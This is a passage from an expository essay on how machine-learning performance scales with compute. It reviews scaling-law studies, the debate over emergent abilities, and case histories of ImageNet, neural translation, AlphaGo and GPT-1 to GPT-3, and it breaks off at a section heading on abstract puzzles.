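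Kaplan and colleagues calculated where their own formula had to fail. Their recipe increased the training text so slowly that, at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the formula would predict a lower loss than that much text could support. They thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and wondered whether Transformers would reach their best performance there. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days months later, and training Grok 4 has since taken nearly 600 times the supposed limit. The contradiction came from the recipe, which DeepMind revised in 2022.

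A better method that changed the exponent would matter a great deal over several orders of magnitude. Hestness and colleagues found almost the same exponent for LSTMs and another recurrent design, and concluded that new designs lower the curve without making it steeper. Gundlach and colleagues later found a steeper curve for Transformers, which is compatible with those measurements because the earlier language experiments included only recurrent networks.

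### Playing strength and the size of the board

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) varied both the difficulty of the task and the amount of compute. The task was Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with up to 10¹² operations on the smallest board and 10¹⁷ on the largest. The whole project needed only about 500 hours of training on consumer GPUs.

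Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 500-point advantage wins about 95% of games. Programs with twice their opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of their games. The odds of winning rise with the ratio of the two programs' compute raised to the power of about 1.25.

This looks like a much larger gain from added compute than language models show, but difficulty also grows quickly with board size. Adding one row and one column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A hundredfold increase in compute is therefore enough for two such additions, and a ten-thousandfold increase is enough for four, from 5 × 5 to 9 × 9.

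Jones had wondered whether playing strength would jump when a network learned a key insight, but saw no such jump. Curves fitted to results on small boards also predicted results on larger ones. Hex could be a special case because its rules are very simple, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength also follows power laws, at least over part of the range, in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers.

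### The price of a lower error rate

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, turned the question round and asked how much computation a given improvement costs. They first derived a minimum from theory. The typical error of a statistical estimate falls no faster than 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of examples, so making it k times smaller takes at least k² times as many examples. Neural networks also work best with more parameters than examples, so the number of parameters has to grow by k² as well. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two:

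k² × k² = k⁴

On this argument, reducing error tenfold takes at least 10,000 times the compute.

Improving performance takes so much computing power because the models are flexible. In a simulation by Thompson and colleagues, only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affected the outcome. A model restricted in advance to those ten needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. A model that considered all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations, or 175 with a technique that favours simple answers. That technique reduced the computation needed far less than it reduced the data needed.

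The fourth-power rule may not always hold. Language models now train on many more tokens than they have parameters, and Hestness and colleagues found that the best network size grew more slowly than the data in every field where they measured it closely. Their top-5 image results imply an exponent of about 3.2, below the supposed minimum of four.

Thompson and colleagues looked at 1,058 papers and fitted exponents to those that reported enough detail. For ImageNet, they measured computation both as the number of operations in a single pass through the network and as the speed of the training hardware multiplied by the time it ran.

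| Task | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the error | Cut in error from 100× the compute | Cut from 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 4 | 16× | 68% | 90% |
| Question answering | 7.7 | 210× | 45% | 70% |
| ImageNet, by operations per pass | 9 | 510× | 40% | 64% |
| ImageNet, by training hardware | 14 | 16,000× | 28% | 48% |
| Object detection, translation, recognizing names in text | about 50 | 10¹⁵× | 9% | 17% |

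The ImageNet exponent of nine has a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9, and compute explained 43% of the variation in results. Systems from different laboratories differ in much besides compute, and controlled experiments give lower exponents. The top-1 image curve that Hestness and colleagues measured implies an exponent of about 5, and their translation curve implies about 16 even if the network grows as fast as the data. They measured translation error differently, but the gap between 16 and the 50 found by comparing papers is large enough to suggest that such comparisons overstate the compute needed.

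### How the ImageNet projections turned out

Thompson and colleagues extended their curves to lower error rates. The best ImageNet error at the time was 11.5%, from a system that had taken roughly 10²³ operations and $1 million. They projected that reaching 5% error would take 10²⁸ operations and $100 billion, and that reaching 1% would cost $10²⁰. They did not expect anyone to pay such sums, and gave the figures to show how much more efficient methods would have to become.

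The projections depend heavily on the choice of curve. They match the exponent of 14, under which cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% takes about 100,000 times the compute. With an exponent of 9, it would take about 1,800 times. Under an exponential curve, which fitted the past data about equally well, reaching a 5% error would cost $10¹⁹, eight orders of magnitude more than under the power law.

A year later, *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) reported an error of 9.55% with a network of nearly two billion parameters. According to the steeper curve, that should have taken about 13 times the compute of the earlier record, set by NoisyStudent. NoisyStudent had used about 1,000 of Google's two-core TPU chips for six days, or about 12,000 core-days. The largest runs by Zhai and colleagues took more than 10,000 core-days on the same type of chip, so they seem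 to have used about as much compute as NoisyStudent. Zhai and colleagues had a better design and three billion labelled images.

More computing power would not have been enough without more images. One mid-sized network could not get below an error of 27% with 30 million images, however long it trained, but it reached 19% with a larger collection. The smallest networks did not improve with extra images.

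Zhai and colleagues also found that error followed a power law for just over two orders of magnitude of compute and then began to level off. Extending their curve suggests that even an unlimited network would make some errors. On a version of the test with corrected labels, the new network scored 90.81%, barely above its predecessor's 90.72%, which is another sign that little room for improvement remained. An error of 5% may therefore be out of reach for this approach however much compute it uses, whereas a curve without a floor would predict that enough compute could achieve it.

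The prediction that computing costs would soon hold the field back has been less accurate. The 10²⁸ operations that Thompson and colleagues considered prohibitive are only about 20 times the estimate for Grok 4. Laboratories were willing to spend far more than seemed plausible in 2020, but they spent it on language models rather than on gaining the last few percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet.

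### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

A 21% or 37% fall in loss doesn't directly show whether a model can add two numbers. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models scored no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

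| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | LaMDA |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | GPT-3 |
| Better answers to word problems when reasoning step by step | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | LaMDA |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | GPT-3 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | PaLM |

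The thresholds span more than four orders of magnitude, and none is fixed by the task alone. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about four times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could do the arithmetic problems. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the thresholds.

The last row of the table shows that a type of design that fails at one scale can succeed with more compute. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test. Its developers suspected that the design was at fault and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later got well above chance with the same type of design as GPT-3 by using about eight times as much compute.

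Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that scoring methods create most of the sudden jumps in ability reported in larger models. Many tests give no credit unless the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are roughly independent, it gets an answer of n tokens right with probability of about pⁿ. As p rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the success rate on a five-token answer rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

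By the same formula, a modest fall in loss can greatly increase the success rate. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.5 nats per token on some task, and ten thousand times the compute lowers it by 37%. The success rate on five-token answers rises from 8% to 21%. On twenty-token answers it rises from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 550, a fortyfold gain that would probably not show up in a test of 100 questions.

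Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, occurred under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other counts only whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. Even with the original scoring, a larger set of questions showed that the small models did better than chance. The researchers could also make image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

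Wei and colleagues had already found that on six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved in small models while the scores stayed flat. They pointed out that this still did not let anyone predict when the scores would start to rise. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists also thought the rescoring had not fully ruled out emergence. A model's usefulness can also jump even when the change inside it is gradual, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the correct one.

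More recent experiments have found sharp changes that remain even with a more gradual measure of performance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same models several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights. On some tasks the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, even when the researchers measured loss. The proportion of successful runs rose smoothly with model size. A laboratory that trains only one model of each size gets one result from each distribution, so a smooth change in the odds of success can look like a sudden jump.

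*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces sudden jumps in ability to the point in training when a network learns which earlier words it must attend to for the task. In ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, that point varied from run to run. These models are tiny by current standards, so the same mechanism may account for fewer of the jumps in large ones.

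Scoring therefore explains many of the original cases, especially those with long answers, while chance in training explains some of the rest.

### What a smooth curve can predict

A curve fitted to small models predicts the loss of a larger one well, provided that the method and type of data stay the same and no other resource runs short. Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

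*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a simple formula predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. Different conditions probably explain much of the disagreement. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such formulas often work in controlled settings. A company can create such a setting by training a series of models with one recipe, but an outsider comparing models from several companies can't.

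*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points to some tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which performance falls with scale before it recovers. In the second case, a forecaster who saw only the decline would wrongly predict that performance would keep falling.

A flat score is also hard to interpret. The task may be beyond the method, or the model may still be at a scale where it can only guess, as GPT-3 was on the word-meaning test. To help distinguish these cases, forecasters can check whether the probability of the correct answer rises with scale among small models, give partial credit, and train several copies of each size of model. These checks require a test of the ability, so they can't predict abilities that nobody has thought to test. Kaplan and colleagues compared the problem to economic growth, where a steady rise in total output doesn't show which technologies produced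 it.

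## Tasks that machine learning came to do in the 2010s

In 2010 no program could reliably name the object in a photograph, beat a professional at Go or write a coherent page of text. By 2020 programs could do all three, and human judges rated machine translation between some languages almost as highly as human translation. In image recognition, translation and Go, new methods arrived at about the same time as large increases in computation. Language models kept nearly the same design from 2018 to 2020 while their training compute grew several thousandfold, so they are the clearest evidence of what scale can do without a change of method.

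### Image recognition

The ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017. The table shows the winning error rates and the number of entries that Park, Liu and colleagues (2017) reported in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Winning approach | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features | 15 |
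| 2012 | 16.4% | AlexNet | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Several deep networks, averaged | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | GoogLeNet | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | ResNet | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | Several deep networks, averaged | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | SENet | 115 |

In the first two years of the contest, researchers wrote the rules for describing a picture by hand, such as measuring the direction of the edges in each small patch. A fairly simple classifier then learned which descriptions went with which labels. AlexNet learned both steps from the pixels. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), it was the only deep network in the 2012 contest, and by 2014 nearly every entry was one.

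The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* put AlexNet's lead at three years of progress at the earlier rate, or six years if progress is measured by the reciprocal of the error. That rate comes from only two earlier contests, and the organizers changed the categories between them. The change in categories does not affect comparisons on the 2010 test images, where AlexNet's error was 17.0% and the best published result from any other method was 25.7%.

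Computing power contributed mainly by making it possible to train such a large network. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) reported a 40-fold speedup from using a GPU instead of an ordinary processor. At that ratio, one ordinary processor would have needed about 440 days for the training that AlexNet's two GPUs finished in five and a half days. The ratio varied with the program and the chips. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022) cites speedups from nearly 20-fold in 2004 to 73-fold in 2008, at which the same training would have taken between seven months and more than two years.

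One such run might have been bearable, but the contest entry averaged the answers of five networks, and developing them took many attempts. According to the University of Toronto's *The neural network that led to a Nobel Prize*, Alex Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it. A small university team could not have done this on ordinary processors, though a company with thousands of them could have. AlexNet therefore needed a large amount of computation rather than GPUs specifically, but GPUs made that computation cheap.

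Earlier researchers had underestimated how much computing power they needed. Dean, who later led Google's AI research, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training a network with 64 processors instead of one, because he believed this would open up more interesting problems. He now estimates that it took about a million times the computing power of 1990 computers.

Once a network could be trained, making it somewhat larger helped much less. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared AlexNet with a version that had half as many feature detectors in most layers and fitted on one GPU. The smaller network's top-5 error was only 1.2 percentage points higher. Cireşan and colleagues found that using nine times as many weights and five times as much training time reduced the error on handwritten digits from 0.49% to 0.35%. They still concluded that hardware progress might matter more than algorithmic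 progress, because an old training method had set the record.

AlexNet's rivals could use the same 1.2 million pictures, so more data does not explain its lead. Krizhevsky and colleagues also entered a version that drew on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures, and its error was 15.3%, about one point lower than without the extra pictures. But the contest's own training set was already far larger than most earlier collections of labelled images, which held tens of thousands. Looking back in 2017, the researchers called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Even 1.2 million pictures were too few for the network's 60 million weights, and it tended to memorize its training images until the researchers added shifted and mirrored copies and switched off random units during training.

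Two design choices had modest effects. Rescaling the output of neighbouring detectors reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 points, and a different way of summarizing small areas of the image reduced it by 0.3. Using a simpler function inside each unit had a larger, indirect effect because it sped up training. On a smaller dataset, a network with this function reached a given training error six times as fast as one without it, and the researchers wrote that they could not otherwise have experimented with networks of this size. Design therefore accounts for part of the gain that appears to come from hardware.

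These measurements can't be used to divide the ten-point lead among the three ingredients, because removing any one of them would probably have removed most of the lead. Networks of this type had existed since the 1980s, but for two decades they didn't have enough data and computation to succeed. More computation would also have done little for the older systems, because learning could improve only their last step. Nobody tested this directly, but the Xerox team that won in 2011 used a similar approach again in 2012 and had an error of 27.1%.

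The effects of data and method are easier to separate in the contest's object-detection task, in which programs had to find and outline every object in a picture. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the 2013 winner scored 22.6 out of 100. The same program scored 26.3 when its developers retrained it on the larger 2014 training set, and their improved method scored 32.0 on that set. The extra data therefore added 3.7 points, and a year of work on the method added another 5.7.

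### What ResNet added

Between AlexNet and ResNet, the compute used to train a single network rose about 20-fold, from 0.0058 to 0.117 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's estimates, and the winning error fell by a factor of 4.6. VGG, a deep network from Oxford that finished second in 2014 with an error of 7.3%, had already used 0.10 to 0.12 petaflop/s-days. ResNet, the last large improvement, halved that error with about the same compute.

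The improvement came from residual connections, shortcuts that made very deep networks trainable. Adding layers to a network should never make it worse, since the extra layers could pass their input on unchanged, but in practice the training procedure failed to find that solution. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the failure by training networks of 18 and 34 layers with and without the shortcuts. With a shortcut, a layer has to learn only a correction to its input.

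| Network | Operations per image | Top-1 error without shortcuts | Top-1 error with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 1.8 billion | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 34 layers | 3.6 billion | 28.5% | 25.0% |

Doubling the computation removed a tenth of the network's errors when it had shortcuts, but made it slightly worse when it didn't. The shortcuts made almost no difference to the small network and added no weights and hardly any computation, so the gain came from combining them with the additional layers. A laboratory that had only bought more chips would have concluded that scaling up no longer improved image recognition.

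Another network from 2015 became the first to pass the published figure for human performance, with an error of 4.94% against 5.1%. The human figure came from one person, who had practised on the contest's pictures and then labelled 1,500 of them. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which presented the network, states that the result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. People lost many points on distinctions such as those among the contest's 120 kinds of dog. Programs had different weaknesses. In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result that any entry had achieved on each category and found perfect scores on 121 of the 1,000 categories but only 59% on the hardest, which included hooks and water bottles.

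Research effort grew along with computation. Entries to the ImageNet competition rose from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016, so some of the later progress came from many more people trying variations on a design that AlexNet had shown to work.

### Translation

Until about 2014, the leading translation programs were phrase-based. They divided a sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations in a table compiled from translated documents, and chose the combination that a separate statistical model rated as most fluent. Researchers compare translation programs by their BLEU score, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with one or more human translations of the same text. The score runs from 0 to 100, and even good human translators score well below 100 because they choose different words.

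Seq2Seq, introduced in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), replaced the phrase table with two neural networks. One turned the whole sentence into a list of numbers, and the other produced the translation from that list. Google's neural system, GNMT, followed in 2016 with more layers and with attention, a mechanism that lets the network look back at particular words of the original as it translates. The Transformer (2017) kept attention but no longer read the sentence word by word. The table gives these systems' scores on a standard English–French test from 2014.

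| System | Year | BLEU | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard phrase-based system | 2014 | 33.3 | no comparable figure |
| Best phrase-based system | 2014 | 37.0 | no comparable figure |
| Seq2Seq, five networks | 2014 | 34.8 | 0.46 |
| GNMT, one network | 2016 | 39.9 | 1.6 |
| Transformer, larger version | 2017 | 41.8 | 0.27 |

Seq2Seq scored about two points below the best phrase-based system. This was significant because Seq2Seq was a general learning method with almost no knowledge of language built in, whereas specialists had refined phrase-based translation for a decade. Training each network took ten days on eight GPUs and roughly 16 times as much computation as AlexNet.

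Small changes in method had large effects at this stage. Reversing the word order of the English sentence raised the score of a single Seq2Seq network from 25.9 to 30.6, apparently because it put the first words of the original close to the first words of the translation. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention to translation. They compared two networks trained on the same text and found that attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. OpenAI estimates that their work took only 0.018 petaflop/s-days of computation, three times as much as AlexNet.

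Published estimates of GNMT's training compute differ by a factor of almost 50, apparently because the lower ones describe the research system that produced the BLEU scores and the higher ones describe the version that Google offered to the public. OpenAI calculated that training on 96 GPUs for nine days took about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, which is close to the figure in the table. It then multiplied by about 32 to reach 79, because the public version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much text. The increase in compute from a single Seq2Seq network to GNMT was therefore about 20- to 30-fold for the research system and almost 900-fold for the public version.

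BLEU scores understate what users gained. Google asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations from 0 to 6. On the English–French test, the phrase-based system averaged 3.87, the neural system 4.46 and human translators 4.82. A gain of just over three BLEU points closed about 60% of the gap to human quality. On sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, the neural system closed between 58% and 87% of the gap, depending on the languages. But a final stage of training that directly optimized BLEU added 0.8 points, and the raters noticed no improvement.

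More computation alone would probably not have produced this change. Google had already scaled up the older approach in 2007, when its researchers built the statistical model of fluency from up to two trillion words, and scores were still rising slowly at that size. The new method alone would not have been enough on the machines of 2000 either, since even Seq2Seq needed the equivalent of 80 GPU-days for each network. Once that much computation was available, method mattered more. The larger Transformer scored higher than GNMT with about a sixth of the operations. The change also required data. This explains why the largest training run was for the public service, which had to handle any text that users typed in.

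### Go

Go has far more possible positions than chess, and nobody had found a simple formula for judging who is ahead. The best programs before 2015 used Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays out thousands of games from the current position with partly random moves, then concentrates further play-outs on the first moves that tend to lead to wins. The leading programs, such as Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached the level of strong amateurs, but had beaten professionals only with a handicap of several free moves at the start.

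DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with two neural networks. One suggested promising moves. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between skilled human players and then improved by playing against itself. The other estimated the chance of winning from a position, and learned from the results of such self-play. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature* described the win over Fan as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away".

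DeepMind published AlphaGo's playing strength on different numbers of chips, with two seconds of thinking time per move, which gives some indication of how much hardware contributed. On the same Elo scale, Crazy Stone rated 1,929 and Fan Hui about 2,900.

| GPUs | Ordinary processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
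| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

In the 2016 essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, used these figures to argue that the victory was less surprising than it seemed, because DeepMind had put far more hardware, data and effort into Go than anyone before. On one GPU, AlphaGo was only about 250 points stronger than Crazy Stone, enough to win about four games in five. On 280 GPUs, it was 1,240 points stronger. Someone who had extrapolated the earlier progress of Go programs and then allowed for a sudden increase in resources would have made a more accurate forecast.

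However, the same table shows that AlphaGo on a single machine with eight GPUs had already covered nearly 80% of the distance between Crazy Stone and the version with 176 GPUs. Using 35 times as many GPUs as that single machine added only 278 points, or about 54 per doubling. The table also measures how AlphaGo responds to hardware, which is little evidence of how the older programs would have responded, since they had no networks to run on GPUs. In a separate test, AlphaGo's move-suggesting network played without any search and won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest freely available program, which simulated 100,000 games per move.

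Brundage's argument is therefore stronger for training than for play. The older programs did little training, so a ratio of AlphaGo's training compute to theirs would not be meaningful. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 50 GPUs for about a month. If each GPU was rated at five trillion operations per second and achieved a third of that, the total was about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, or about 400 times the compute used to train AlexNet. Few university groups working on Go could have paid for that in 2015.

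Later versions became much stronger while using fewer chips in play.

| Version | Date | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero used no human games and started with random moves. Its search, guided by a neural network, repeatedly found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network then learned to predict those moves and the winner of each game. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The strongest version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, roughly equal to the version of AlphaGo that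 played Fan Hui using 176 GPUs.

DeepMind also measured the effects of two design changes while keeping the training games the same. Adopting the shortcuts that He and colleagues had developed for ImageNet raised the rating by over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Each gain was more than twice the gain from increasing the number of GPUs from 8 to 280. The contribution of extra training cannot be estimated precisely, because OpenAI's disputed estimate of the training computation for AlphaGo Zero is nearly 800 times the figure calculated here for the first AlphaGo, while Epoch AI's is only about three times that figure.

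AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, used the same procedure to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, changing only the rules. It learned chess in nine hours, with 5,000 TPUs playing the practice games, and then won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against the chess program Stockfish. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Some chess programmers objected to the conditions of that match, but AlphaZero also won a longer and fairer match, whose results DeepMind published in 2018.

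Neither hardware nor method alone would have been enough for Go in 2015. Tree search without learned evaluation of moves and positions had stalled well below professional strength, and the networks needed more computation to train than earlier groups had. Go is also unusual because a program given the rules can generate as many correctly scored games as the available computation allows, so computation can replace human examples. Image recognition and translation lack this advantage because a person has to supply the correct label or translation.

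### Language models from GPT to GPT-3

OpenAI's first three GPT models are all Transformers trained on ordinary text, with only small changes in design. GPT-2 has a rescaling step in a different place within each layer, some of GPT-3's layers use only nearby words, and each new model can process passages twice as long as the previous model could.

| | GPT | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2018 | February 2019 | May 2020 |
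| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | About 7,000 books | 8 million web pages | Filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia |
| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | About 1 | About 9 | 3,640 |

OpenAI did not publish a figure for GPT-2. The estimate of nine assumes that its 32 TPUs ran for a week at a third of their rated speed, and it could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. The total increase from GPT to GPT-3 was around 3,800-fold, probably with about one order of magnitude between GPT and GPT-2 and more than two and a half between GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT had trained for a month on eight GPUs, and the same eight would have needed more than 300 years to train GPT-3. Chips improved perhaps twofold over this period, so nearly all the growth came from spending.

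GPT needed further training on thousands of labelled examples before it could do a new task. After that training, it set records on nine of twelve tests, including questions about school reading passages. This approach advanced quickly. Hernandez and Brown note that programs reached the human level within nine months on GLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with seven years on ImageNet and fifteen years on handwritten digits.

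GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without any labelled examples. On LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, it raised the best score from 19% to 53%. It also answered questions about a text and produced rudimentary summaries when a user added "TL;DR:" after an article. Most of these abilities were too weak to be useful. Its French-to-English translations scored 11.5 on BLEU, and it answered only 4% of a set of factual questions correctly.

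GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in the user's request, with no change to its weights. For instance, if the request contained several sums with their answers, it would complete the next one. Researchers call this few-shot learning. In the 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues tested this ability on dozens of tasks.

- On LAMBADA it scored 86%.
- On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 71% without looking anything up, compared with 60.5% for the best specially trained system under the same restriction.
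- It translated French into English with a BLEU score of 39, more than three times that of GPT-2.
- It added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and three-digit numbers with about 80%, but managed only about 10% with five digits.
- People asked to tell its short news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The differences between GPT-2 and GPT-3 reflect changes in the training text as well as in scale. OpenAI had removed most non-English pages from GPT-2's training text, while about 7% of the words in GPT-3's were in other languages. That must account for some of the improvement in translation.

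Brown and colleagues removed this difficulty by training eight models of different sizes on the same mixture of text, with the same method and number of tokens. From the smallest model to the largest, training compute rose 1,400-fold and the few-shot score on TriviaQA rose from 7% to 71%, improving with each increase in size. The model with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right only about half the time, while the largest model, trained with roughly 14 times as much compute, almost always got them right. The scoring method may partly explain why such jumps look sudden, but the largest model could do arithmetic that the smaller ones could not do reliably.

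This is the only one of the four histories in which added computation, with the method held fixed, took a system from failing at many tasks to doing them. But the increase began from the Transformer, whose advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, and it relied on web text that OpenAI had to collect and filter, so it does not show that computation would have been enough with the methods of 2010. Better methods alone would not have been enough either, since the smallest of the eight models had the same design and training text as GPT-3 but answered few questions correctly.

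Despite its scale, GPT-3 still fell short on some tasks. It scored 71.8 out of 100 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, when shown 32 examples of each task, while a model with extra training on each task had scored 89. On tests that required comparing two sentences, GPT-3 often did little better than chance. The effect of scale is harder to isolate in later models, because developers added training on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers, and published less about their methods.

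### Sutton's and Brooks's readings of the decade

In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay of March 2019, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress eventually stalls, and a breakthrough then comes from scaling up search and learning. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He attributed the pattern to the steady fall in the price of computation, which most researchers ignored because they planned as if the available computing power would stay the same.

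Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. Brooks argued that machine learning still depended on human ingenuity, but in a different place. People designed the convolutional networks that succeeded in vision, and built in the knowledge that an object remains the same when it moves across the picture. People also collected and labelled the training data, in quantities that no child needs. Brooks thought a better lesson would take account of everything a solution requires, including human work and energy, and doubted that chips would keep improving as they had.

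The case histories support Sutton's claim that general methods beat those built on human knowledge. Learned features replaced hand-designed ones in vision, and a general network replaced the phrase table in translation. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without human games, became stronger than its predecessors. Krizhevsky and colleagues had expressed much the same view in 2017, writing that learning beats programming on complicated tasks, given enough computation and data.

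These results support Brooks on what was needed to achieve them. The deeper network that He and colleagues trained performed worse than a shallower one until they added shortcuts, and two design decisions added about 1,200 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. Even GPT-3 used an architecture that people had devised three years earlier for translation. The two essays conflict less than their titles suggest, since Sutton recommended methods that can use more computation, and people have to find those methods. The essays differ on how a laboratory should spend additional money. Sutton's reading favours general methods and patience while computation gets cheaper, whereas Brooks's favours looking for structure that would make the extra computation unnecessary.

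For a funder, the histories suggest that Sutton's advice holds only when a method is already improving with scale. A hundredfold increase in computation greatly helped such methods, as with GPT-2 in 2019, but did little for methods that had stopped improving, such as plain networks with too many layers. A small experiment with two or three sizes was enough to distinguish the two cases.

### A sample chosen for its successes

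These four tasks are famous because machine learning succeeded at them, so we cannot tell from them how often a large increase in computation leads to a new ability. The data behind the trends have the same bias. OpenAI chose which results to include in its count of training compute partly because they were well known. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that they measured only tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which researchers already agreed there had been great progress. They expected similar gains on similar tasks, but thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on others, such as some kinds of reasoning.

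The four tasks also shared features that made success more likely. Each had a clear score, and each had either millions of existing examples or a simulator that could produce them. Wrong answers during training did no harm. Many tasks in the physical world have none of these advantages.

The choice of tasks also depends on its date. A list drawn up at the end of 2016 would have included images, speech and Go, but probably not most language tasks. On several standard language tests, including analogy questions from American college entrance exams, the best systems did not use deep networks, and neural methods were no further ahead than the earlier trend would have predicted. Three and a half years later, GPT-3 made language the leading example of what scale could do. If more computation had not yet improved performance on a task by 2016, it might never do so, or the task might need the Transformer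 and a few more orders of magnitude of computation. OpenAI noted in its analysis of training compute that massive computation sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms.

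## Tasks where large gains in computing power and algorithms changed little

Some tasks improved little during the 2010s, although researchers working on them had access to the same chips and methods as everyone else. Programs failed at simple visual puzzles, tiny changes to a picture made image networks misclassify it, and cars needed a human driver almost everywhere. In three busy research fields, much of the reported progress disappeared in fair comparisons of old and new methods. Programs have since solved most of the puzzles, and driverless taxis operate in many American cities, which makes it easier to see what was missing for those tasks in the 2010s.

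### Abstract puzzles

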